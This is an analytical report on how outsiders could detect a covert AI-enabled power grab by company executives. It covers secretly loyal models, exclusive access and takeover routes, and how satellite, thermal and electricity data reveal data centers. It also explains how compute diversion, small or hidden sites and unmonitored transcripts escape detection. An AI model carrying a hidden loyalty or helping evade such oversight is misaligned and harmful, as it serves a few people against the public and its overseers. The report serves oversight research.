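# What outsiders could detect of a covert AI power grab, and how soon

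## How a covert AI power grab would work and where it would leave traces

A covert AI power grab is a hidden attempt by a small group to use advanced AI to gain illegitimate control over a state or society. The group could be in a government or an army, but the focus here is on a handful of people at the top of a leading AI company, who already run the most capable systems and decide who else may use them. A company also gains power when it wins customers, lobbies a legislature or outspends its rivals, but these means are legitimate because the law allows them and opponents can contest them. The attempt is covert if the group hides its purpose, even though its buildings, chips and models may be common knowledge.

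Outsiders are people with neither inside access nor an inside source, such as journalists, researchers, investors, rival companies, and regulators who read public filings. This report examines what they could detect without leaks or whistleblowers. An employee who talks might well be the most likely way for a plot to come out, but plotters who can hand their work to AI need fewer human helpers, so fewer people could talk. Outsiders then depend on signatures, meaning traces of an activity that they can observe without a leak, such as a building site, a chip order, or a model that customers can no longer use.

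### Three routes around other people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the main routes to an AI power grab. The paper, published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, starts from the observation that even dictators need other people's cooperation. This need spreads power through a society, because soldiers can refuse orders and civil servants can resign or go to the press. Advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation in three ways.

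An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. Forethought imagines a company that trains a system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want further ethical limits, but management rejects them, saying they would harm productivity. The system will then carry out orders that are unethical but legal, including an order to tamper with the next generation of models.

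Such tampering could give a model a secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the term when someone has intentionally caused a model to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who operate, audit or use it. The loyalty may be narrow, with the model taking one fixed action in response to a particular trigger, or broad, with the model checking every situation for a chance to help that actor.

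The remaining route is exclusive access, in which only a few executives can use systems that surpass human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. This would give them an advantage that nobody else could check. Forethought expects executives to have plausible grounds for demanding unrestricted and unmonitored use, and enough influence to direct computing capacity to their own projects.

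These routes reinforce one another. A chief executive with obedient AI researchers can order them to make the next models secretly loyal. Those models then help build their successors and pass the loyalty on, until an army or a ministry buys a system that has it.

In April 2025 Forethought wrote that all of this depended on AI far more advanced than the systems of the time. Companies have since been quickly replacing staff with AI, for commercial reasons. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, AI writes more than 90 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, and the share of research and development work that AI leads under human supervision rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. People still set the broad direction and make the consequential decisions, so a plot today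 would have to get past them.

Exclusive access is the more contestable assumption because it requires a lasting lead over rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from a career-advice organization, points out that strong competition could leave many groups with capable models. A plot may also need less force than it seems. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson argues that a coup works by persuading everyone that it has already succeeded. It could be enough for a tenth of an automated army to obey the plotters if the rest defaulted to inaction. If Davidson is right, outsiders may be looking for something quite small.

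### Data centers, chips and the units that measure them

All three routes require computing capacity, which is the source of most of the physical evidence. An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), though Google and Amazon design their own. Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks the industry through satellite images and permits. It defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that run AI chips and share a hardware owner or operator. Its database covers 96 of these data centers.

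Training a model means using large amounts of data to adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. The same data center can do both, and its chips look the same whether the model running on them is planning a coup or drafting emails.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s.

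IT power is the electrical power available to the servers, network and storage in a data center. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50 percent. How much computing a megawatt of IT power supports depends on the type of chip. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 takes about 1,450 watts including its share of server and network power, so a megawatt supports roughly 690 of them. A megawatt powering Nvidia's newer GB200 yields about 1,210 H100-equivalents. An outsider who knows a site's IT power but guesses the wrong chip can therefore misjudge its computing capacity by three quarters.

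Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts of IT power, computing capacity equivalent to just over a million H100s, and a capital cost of about $31 billion. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. This split is common, and the user is harder to identify than the owner. Epoch AI names an owner for 86 of its 96 sites and a user for 71, and it marks some of these identifications as only likely or speculative.

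### One attempt, step by step

Suppose a chief executive and two colleagues at an AI company decide to seize power. They need computing capacity for their own ends, a stronger model than anyone else has, and a way to hide the model's activity from the employees who would normally see it. With these they can plan, acquire influence or force, and then try to take power.

| Step | Trace it could leave | Who holds the record |
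|---|---|---|
| Reserve computing capacity | If new: construction, a grid connection, chip orders. If existing: a changed entry in the company's schedule of computing jobs | Permit offices, utilities, suppliers and satellite operators; otherwise the company, perhaps its cloud provider |
| Withhold a model | A longer gap between releases; public models weaker than the company's computing would suggest | Anyone can read the release history; only the company knows what it has kept back |
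| Replace or bypass staff | Departures, fewer vacancies, fewer papers; changed access lists | Job sites, professional profiles and journals; the company for access lists |
| Plan | Transcripts of work with the model | The company alone |
| Gain influence or physical force | Government contracts, lobbying and ownership filings; factories and orders for parts | Public registers, procurement offices, suppliers, permit offices |
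| Act | Open events | Everyone |

The public record has the most information about the rows near the bottom of the table, where it is least useful. Near the top, much depends on what companies choose to disclose. Companies report on individual models when they release them to the public, as Pistillo and colleagues note, so a model that is never released may never appear in a report. The reports also leave out how much of the companies' internal research AI has taken over.

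Planning a power grab would leave a detailed written record in internal transcripts, which no outsider can access and few insiders look at. Pistillo and colleagues infer from Anthropic's disclosures that the company's most-used internal platform produces roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 of these, and people read about 50.

Training a secret loyalty into a model leaves no distinctive physical trace. It needs no special building or equipment, and the electricity a training run uses doesn't show what the model is learning. Any evidence would be in the model's behavior or internal workings. Sometimes the behavior is enough to detect a bias. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which xAI acknowledged was unintended. A deliberate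 loyalty can be much harder to find. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave openly available models a narrow secret loyalty. Auditors who could only question the models from outside failed to tell them from ordinary ones, even when they knew the broad structure of what they were looking for.

Three of the four military paths Forethought describes use the state's own weapons. The armed forces deploy autonomous systems whose chain of command favors one person, systems with a secret loyalty, or systems that the plotters can hack. Outsiders would see ordinary military purchases. Only the fourth path, a secret build-out, requires the group to make its own weapons. Forethought calls building a private force today "inherently slow and visible", since it takes many people a long time, and argues that automated design and manufacturing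 would make secrecy far easier. Automation would leave fewer witnesses, but a robot factory would still occupy land, draw power and consume materials. A plot would be harder to detect if an executive openly built a large robotics industry for profit and turned it to weapons only when the government tried to break up the company. Outsiders would have seen the factories for years, but the innocent explanation would have been true for most of that time.

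### New capacity and diversion

Most outside detection depends on the distinction between new capacity and diversion, shown in the first row of the table. New capacity means data centers, chips or equipment that the group acquires for the hidden purpose. Diversion means using computing capacity that is already built and publicly known.

New computing capacity takes a lot of power and equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which has to come from a grid or an on-site power plant. The project also needs builders and suppliers of chips and cooling equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the resulting sources of evidence as suppliers' statements and documents, satellite and infrared images, news reports and social media posts. It adds that such methods would struggle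 to detect a data center that is underwater or otherwise well hidden, and that several are useful mainly for guiding inspectors, which journalists and investors don't have.

Diverting chips at an existing site requires none of this. The site is already built, its power contract is years old, and only the job the chips run changes. Developers also have many chips to divert. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.19 million, nearly all of it rented. The companies that rent out this capacity know how much they supply and to whom, but may not know what the tenant trains on it. Epoch AI's estimates are too imprecise to reveal a diversion of one or two percent. For OpenAI, the 90 percent interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million, a range wider than the entire fleet that Epoch AI attributes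 to SpaceXAI, another of the five leading developers.

Secret work on an unreleased model would not look odd to someone who could see the total, either. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments, data generation and models that were never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the released models' shares were 23 and 12 percent. Three companies are a small sample, but at all of them most research computing did not directly produce a public product.

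Nuclear inspectors have used a similar distinction for decades. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists three separate objectives for countries under comprehensive agreements: detecting the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The agency uses "diversion" to mean removing material from peaceful use. For computing, the word also covers what the agency calls misuse, because computing power can be diverted without anything leaving the building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) divides its proposals for AI in much the same way, into mechanisms for finding covert projects and mechanisms for verifying what declared chips are doing.

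Nuclear safeguards can miss diversion even where inspectors have access. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, considers plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, where the books and the measurements routinely disagree by 0.5 to 1 percent of throughput. Cochran calculates that a state with a large declared plant could stay within that margin and take roughly enough plutonium for a bomb in about a month without detection, "absent an informer". Outsiders watching an AI company have no access to its facilities and, by assumption, no informer.

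Diversion can supply computing for research, planning, persuasion and hacking, but it cannot supply drones or factories. A group that relies entirely on diversion has to gain physical force through institutions that already have it, and its dealings with those institutions may be the first thing outsiders can see.

### Conversion time and exposure time

A signature helps only if outsiders see it early enough. In the IAEA's nuclear definitions, which Cochran quotes, conversion time is the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon, and detection time is the longest that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, the agency estimated a conversion time of 7 to 10 days, but its inspection goal was one month. Cochran also objected that even prompt detection would leave diplomats no time to stop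 the bomb.

In a power grab, conversion means turning an advantage in AI into political, military or economic control. Conversion time runs from the first preparatory step until exposure could no longer stop the attempt, which may come well before anyone acts openly. Exposure time starts at the same step and runs until outsiders know enough to act and begin to do so. This definition takes Cochran's objection into account. Exposure time is the sum of four delays: the time it takes for a trace to appear, for the data to reach someone, for that person to understand them, and for somebody with the power to intervene to start doing so. Exposure can stop the attempt only if exposure time is shorter than conversion time.

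Whether the group builds new capacity or diverts existing chips could determine whether outsiders act in time. As a hypothetical example, suppose the point of no return comes 18 months after the first step. If the group clears land for a secret data center in month 4, a satellite image is available in month 5, analysts work out what is odd about the site by month 11, and a regulator opens an inquiry in month 15, three months before the point of no return. If the group diverts existing chips instead, the first outward trace is an unusual government contract in month 14. With the same delays, the inquiry opens in month 25, seven months too late.

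## Satellite, aerial and thermal images of data centers

A group that builds new computing capacity usually has to clear land first, and anyone with an internet connection can see cleared land in satellite images. Satellite and aerial images are good for recognizing a data center, estimating how much power it can use and following its construction. They are much less useful for finding an unknown site, and they can't show what the computers inside are doing.

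### Recognizing a data center

The chips are indoors, so analysts look for the equipment that keeps them running. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organization compiles its database, lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling equipment sits beside the buildings or on their roofs, usually as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators stand in rows along the walls. A substation, where transformers lower the voltage of power from the grid, looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables, although in China it is often inside a building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, adds that a large hall with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

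Cooling is the most useful of these clues because AI chips produce so much heat in so little space. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air conditioning can't remove that much heat, so water carries it outdoors to either a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates, or an air-cooled chiller, a refrigeration unit that blows air over its coils. But cooling is less obvious at some sites, such as the standard Amazon Web Services building, which has no visible cooling fans outside and can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

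The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with pixels ten meters across, which are sharp enough to show cleared land or a new roof. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes pixels of 30 centimeters or less. Commercial operators sell images that sharp, and the Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent one at hundreds to several thousand dollars. At that price, an analyst can afford to check a suspicious site but not to search a continent.

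Most searches therefore begin with a tip. Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Mississippi, searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. It also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for part of a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio. But the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers without a tip, since the buildings may be too generic to stand out.

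Coverage has nonetheless grown quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at 44 percent by mid-September 2026 and 46 percent on December 3, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest may be in sites below 100 megawatts, which attract less attention, or in countries that the researchers have only begun to cover, but it could include a secret data center. The coverage figure is also weak evidence that the method would find a data center whose owner wanted to hide it, because company announcements and press reports led the researchers to so many of the sites.

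### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment limits how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas turn the result into power:

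IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power, and peak PUE is that ratio calculated from capacities instead of average use. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

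One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the first part of the calculation. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, three gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat. The permit therefore implies 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts, which is within one percent of the estimate from the image.

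Since the cooling overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE, 210.5 megawatts of cooling would suggest an IT power of roughly 175 to 210 megawatts. Yet Epoch AI's database entry *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts for each building, presumably because the towers have a lot of spare capacity. Counting towers alone would have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of more than two, which is why Epoch AI also uses permits, company statements and chip data. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it compared six such estimates of total power per building, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

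Epoch AI believes that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The cooling model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of other available figures. That is a good result, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that errors could reach a factor of two, because a satellite can't measure how hard a cooling unit is designed to work.

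Misidentifying equipment can make a power estimate badly wrong. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, not cooling towers. This mistake was noticeable because the estimate was so implausible, but one that produced a believable number could go unnoticed for much longer.

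For detecting a covert project, the ordinary margin of error in power estimates matters more than occasional large errors. If analysts estimate a site at 500 megawatts and are accurate to within a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be anywhere from about 360 to 700 megawatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, which needs about 145 megawatts of IT power, would fit within that range without contradicting the images. New capacity may therefore be harder to notice at a known site than in an empty field.

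Images don't show which chips are inside a data center, so estimating computing capacity from power requires another inference. When Epoch AI lacks direct information, it infers the chip type from what the owner was buying at the time, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. The estimate depends heavily on the chip type. In its Omaha entry, Epoch AI estimates that the first building, which opened in 2024 with 79 megawatts of IT power, had the equivalent of 40,000 H100s. It expects a fourth building, which has the same IT power and could look identical from above, to add the equivalent of about 304,000 in 2028.

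### Following construction

Images are most useful during a data center's construction. The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages an analyst can follow: clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, then cooling equipment and substations. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

How much warning images of construction give depends on how fast the builder works. At Omaha, clearing began in November 2021 and the first building was running by April 2024, more than 28 months later. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation. But Epoch AI notes that xAI reportedly built its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, after being told to expect two years. An analyst who checks a region twice a year could miss the whole construction of a site like that.

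Satellites pass over often enough, clouds permitting, but someone has to decide where to look and pay for sharp images, and that causes the delay. When Epoch AI updated its entry on Google's Omaha site in September 2026, the latest high-resolution image was from May. A third building looked nearly complete in that image, so Epoch estimated that it had started operating at the end of June. Before that, almost seven months had passed between consecutive dated observations of the building. Nobody had reason to check more often on a Google site that was on schedule, but a secret site that looked unremarkable would get no more attention.

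Satellite images can contradict a company's account of construction, as they did in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On October 15, 2024, the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground there on a 100-megawatt data center, to open by the third quarter of 2025. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supported the claim that work had begun, showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil inside it. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this with an image from April 3, in which parts of the foundations were still missing. In an image from August 22, the metal framework was still only nearing completion. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures." Khazna's April update also pushed back the opening, giving December 2026 as the date for the initial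 phase.

Khazna had overstated its progress, whereas a plotter would want to understate it. The images would expose an understatement just as well, provided that somebody was already comparing them with a company's claims. The earliest picture of Ajman is more relevant to a secret site. It was taken on May 3, 2024, five months before the announcement, and shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. These turned out to be the start of a large data center, but at the time they could have been almost anything.

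An aerial photograph taken on March 31, 2025, on a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, shows 35 gas turbines that xAI was using to generate its own electricity at Colossus. The photograph can't show whether the turbines were legal, and accounts of that differ. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI had an offer of permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and calls the rest a clear violation. Epoch AI says more cautiously that xAI may have installed turbines before receiving permits.

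After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and by July 2025 it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19 shows 12. This case is encouraging for outside detection because people with no access to the site documented something the company was doing, and its behavior changed within months. But they knew where to look, the neighbors had a reason to care about the turbines, and permits gave them a number to compare with the photograph. They also didn't need to know what the computers were for. The flight came about seven months after Colossus began operating, which would be slow if the computers themselves were the danger.

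### How small a site can be before images miss it

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as sites shrink. The paper is about international agreements to limit AI, under which governments would have to find undeclared chips, but a private group would face the same physical constraints. Cooling equipment accounts for most of the difference in detectability between large and small sites.

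| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling outside | Could images reveal it if nobody is hiding it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly yes |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-meter container | No |

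A 10-megawatt site stands out because it has far more cooling equipment than most buildings its size. The chips need only about 2,000 square meters of floor. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to deserve a closer look, though a one-megawatt site would show nothing unusual.

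The best test of this threshold comes from the researcher Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 built a classifier to pick out data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be somewhat lower than 10, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. The classifier's success on large sites also doesn't show how many factories and hospitals it would wrongly flag if someone ran it over a whole country. An analyst would have to check each false alarm, perhaps by buying a commercial image.

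The threshold depends on heat, so more efficient chips let a site do more computing without crossing it. Ten megawatts of IT power can run about 6,900 H100s. If the projection for Omaha's fourth building is right, the chips that Google installs in 2028 will deliver the computing power of about 38,000 H100s with the same 10 megawatts. Unless detection improves, the largest site that could pass for an ordinary building will have several times as much computing power within a few years.

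All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They stress the uncertainty of this estimate, and their upper figure depends partly on how many of the world's chips have a known owner. Epoch AI puts the cluster behind Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, at about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would be less than 6 percent of the computing capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A group planning to train a model well ahead of its rivals would probably need more capacity than it could hide this way. Running many copies of a model it already had would take less capacity than training a new one.

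Outsiders have their best chance of detecting a data center during construction, even if it is on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Optical and radar satellites couldn't see it in operation, and its heat would rarely show at the surface. But building it would require ships that outsiders can track. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and fewer can lay the heavy power cables such a site would need. The paper concludes that only a well-funded state could manage the project, and that an ordinary-looking industrial building on land would be an easier way to hide computers. If outsiders miss the construction of a site, on land or at sea, they have to recognize it from what it gives off while running.

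### Whether a site is running

A finished building may stand empty for months while its owner waits for chips or power. Ordinary photographs can give good clues about when it starts operating. Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan appears smeared with colored fringes, while a stationary one looks sharp. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, which covers a Meta data center in Utah, treats such fringes on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings there are operating.

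Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the same method to a site in Inner Mongolia, where local records are unlikely to help an outsider much. On March 5, 2026, water vapor was visible above some of the towers at one building, which suggested that it was still running. Another building had towers but no vapor, and a crane stood over it, so Epoch judged that it wasn't yet at full capacity. By May 12 that second building was structurally complete, some of its fans showed colored fringes, and cars had appeared out front. It could have started operating at any point in the ten weeks between the two observations.

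*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that thermal images might reveal a working data center, because its chips run constantly and keep its temperature within a narrow range all day. Until recently, satellite thermal images were too coarse to be much use for this. Landsat 8's free thermal images have pixels 100 meters across, as Teague and colleagues note, so a single pixel can cover an entire building. The company SatVu sells thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels, and in December 2025 it published one of a large bitcoin-mining center in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu 2025). The news report *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* quotes the company as saying that the image shows clearly which parts of the site are active and which are dormant.

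SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that heat can reveal that a data center has started running days or weeks before its owner announces it. The paper is a sales pitch to investors and offers no published comparison between the company's readings and known start dates. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research, though it expects useful detail at a resolution of 3.5 meters. Bitcoin machines turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do, so a warm roof shows that something inside is using power but not what it is.

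A drone with a thermal camera can get closer. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, another company that monitors construction, describes a flight over the Vineland data center on March 9, 2026. A 50-megawatt unit there had a reported start date of October 2025, and all its cooling equipment was in place, but the thermal review found that it was still not operating five months later. An outsider relying on the reported date would have overestimated the site's operating capacity by 50 megawatts.

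Even when a site is clearly running, counting its equipment gives only an upper limit on its power use. Epoch AI finds that data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A site could therefore take on a good deal of extra work without new equipment.

### The dispute over satellites

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing industry, argued that satellite images are a limited guide to the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their position, it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from an image. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes detecting construction from orbit as promising, but says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others and may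 have trouble telling data centers from other industrial buildings.

According to the Federation's study, satellites are useful for checking visible construction against what companies say and for making broad estimates of capacity, even though they can't detect chips. Ajman is a fair example of the first use. For Colossus, the study cites capacity estimates based on cooling equipment that ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300.

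Epoch AI's work suggests that power capacity is no longer so hard to estimate. Its estimates are off by less than a factor of 1.4 in most cases, which is accurate enough to rank the world's largest sites. Cooling can also help to tell AI from other computing. At Horinger, Epoch AI classed two of the campus's three zones as AI facilities because they had far more cooling than ordinary servers would need, and left out the third. Heim and Pilz's point about chips has held up better, because estimates of their number and type still rely on sales records, company statements and guesses about who bought what. Analysts would have none of these for a site with an unknown owner.

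The two sides disagree about whether images can measure computing capacity. Even an accurate measurement would not be enough to detect a power grab, because it is normal for an AI company to own a large data center. Images also don't show who uses the chips. Even at Omaha, where Google owns the chips, Epoch AI lists the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, as the user but marks this as speculative. Confirming the user would still not show what the chips are used for. If an executive reassigned a tenth of the chips at a busy site to a private project, the fans would keep running and the same cars would be parked outside.

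## Electricity use and what it reveals about computing

When chips switch to a hidden task, the building looks the same, but its electricity use may change. Whether anyone notices depends on where they measure. The public can read statistics for whole regions or utilities, as well as applications and permits for individual sites. A utility has each customer's meter readings. Only an on-site instrument that takes several readings a second can detect the rapid changes in power use caused by the computing itself, and outsiders don't have one.

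### What anyone can read

Most public electricity data in the United States comes from the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency. EIA (2025) describes ten surveys of the companies that produce, deliver and sell power, including annual and monthly surveys and one daily survey. A data center therefore appears in most of them only as part of its utility's sales.

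| Public series | Time resolution | Usual delay | Smallest unit described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand reported by grid operators | Hourly | About a day or less | A grid operator's area, or part of it |
| Monthly electricity sales | Monthly | About two months | A state or a larger utility |
| Annual electricity sales | Yearly | Nine or ten months after the year ends | One utility |
| Proposed data center survey | Yearly | Collected the following year, published later | National totals |

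The figures available soonest are also the least specific. Epoch AI puts New York City's peak demand at 11 gigawatts. A hidden load of 20 megawatts would add less than 0.2 percent to that, far less than a warm afternoon adds. Electricity sales figures are better for tracking the growth of a whole industry. In Oregon, data centers' share of electricity use rose from about 3 percent to about 23 percent in a decade, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use* (2026). One large site might stand out in the annual sales of a small rural utility, but probably not in those of a big one.

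National figures for data centers' electricity use are estimates because there is no complete set of measurements. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) starts from equipment shipments and models how much power each device uses. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) compiles details of 403 large sites and estimates their consumption, which Fortune reports as about 82 terawatt-hours a year in total. A 20-megawatt load running all year would use 0.2 percent of that, well within the uncertainty of any such estimate. More fundamentally, shipment-based figures can't reveal equipment that nobody knew about, because they infer electricity use from known equipment.

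On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed an annual survey to get better data on every data center designed for at least one megawatt of IT power. It expects the survey to reach 1,400 respondents. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the survey would run in 2027 and ask about the previous year, so a site that started up in January 2027 would first report in 2028. In the hypothetical plot described earlier, with a point of no return 18 months after the first step, the answers could easily arrive too late. The published results also wouldn't identify the site, because EIA would release only aggregate figures under a federal confidentiality law.

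It isn't clear whether companies would have to answer EIA's new survey. EIA said in April that it planned a mandatory survey, according to Senator Warren's office (2026), but Voltgrid News found nothing in the November notice about whether the new survey would be mandatory. In the voluntary pilot surveys it launched in March, EIA (2026) asked 196 companies about at least one site each. When EIA tried to survey cryptocurrency miners in 2024, two mining companies sued, complaining that the survey was rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters. EIA then withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had collected, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Companies will fight such surveys even if they only want to keep their costs private, so an AI company's resistance would be little evidence that it was hiding a power grab.

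Applications for grid connections are more promising because they concern individual sites and are filed before the site draws power. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, has proposed reviewing large new loads and power plants together in a single year-long study (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A secret data center that needed a new connection there could leave records a year before it drew any power.

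That paper trail would be one of many, some of them left by speculative projects that are never built. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes new tariffs and other measures to weed out such projects. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports a filing in which the Department of Energy argued for continuously tracking whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled. The department wants to assign costs fairly, but the same tracking would help an outsider notice a project that was listed as inactive while its site kept drawing power.

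New rules may also create a list of the largest electricity users. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says federal regulators have approved a proposal that utilities report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a registry. Congress also passed a bill on December 1 that would add computing sites to EIA's annual utility form. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that the grid operator PJM and NERC, which writes reliability standards, both sent regulators proposals on computing loads in November. But a site with about 38,000 H100s would fall below the 50-megawatt threshold, and the registry would help journalists only if someone made it public.

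Air permits cover generators and gas turbines. In the United States, they are usually public and list the equipment a site may install. xAI's critics used such permits in Memphis. A permit sets only an upper limit on generation, though, so a site permitted for 200 megawatts might generate half of that or none.

### What a utility knows

A utility can see a single customer's electricity demand hour by hour or more often, a level of detail not available in any public data series. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, an analyst looking for a data center in these records would look for demand that is high, continuous and nearly flat, since most commercial buildings use much more power during the day than at night.

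Many customers besides AI data centers have a flat demand for electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. They also point to 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and to smelters, paper mills and chemical plants that run around the clock. At one megawatt, the candidates include large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. At 100 kilowatts, there are millions of candidates in the United States alone. A utility can therefore easily see a flat demand of 10 megawatts, but can't tell from that alone that the customer is an AI data center.

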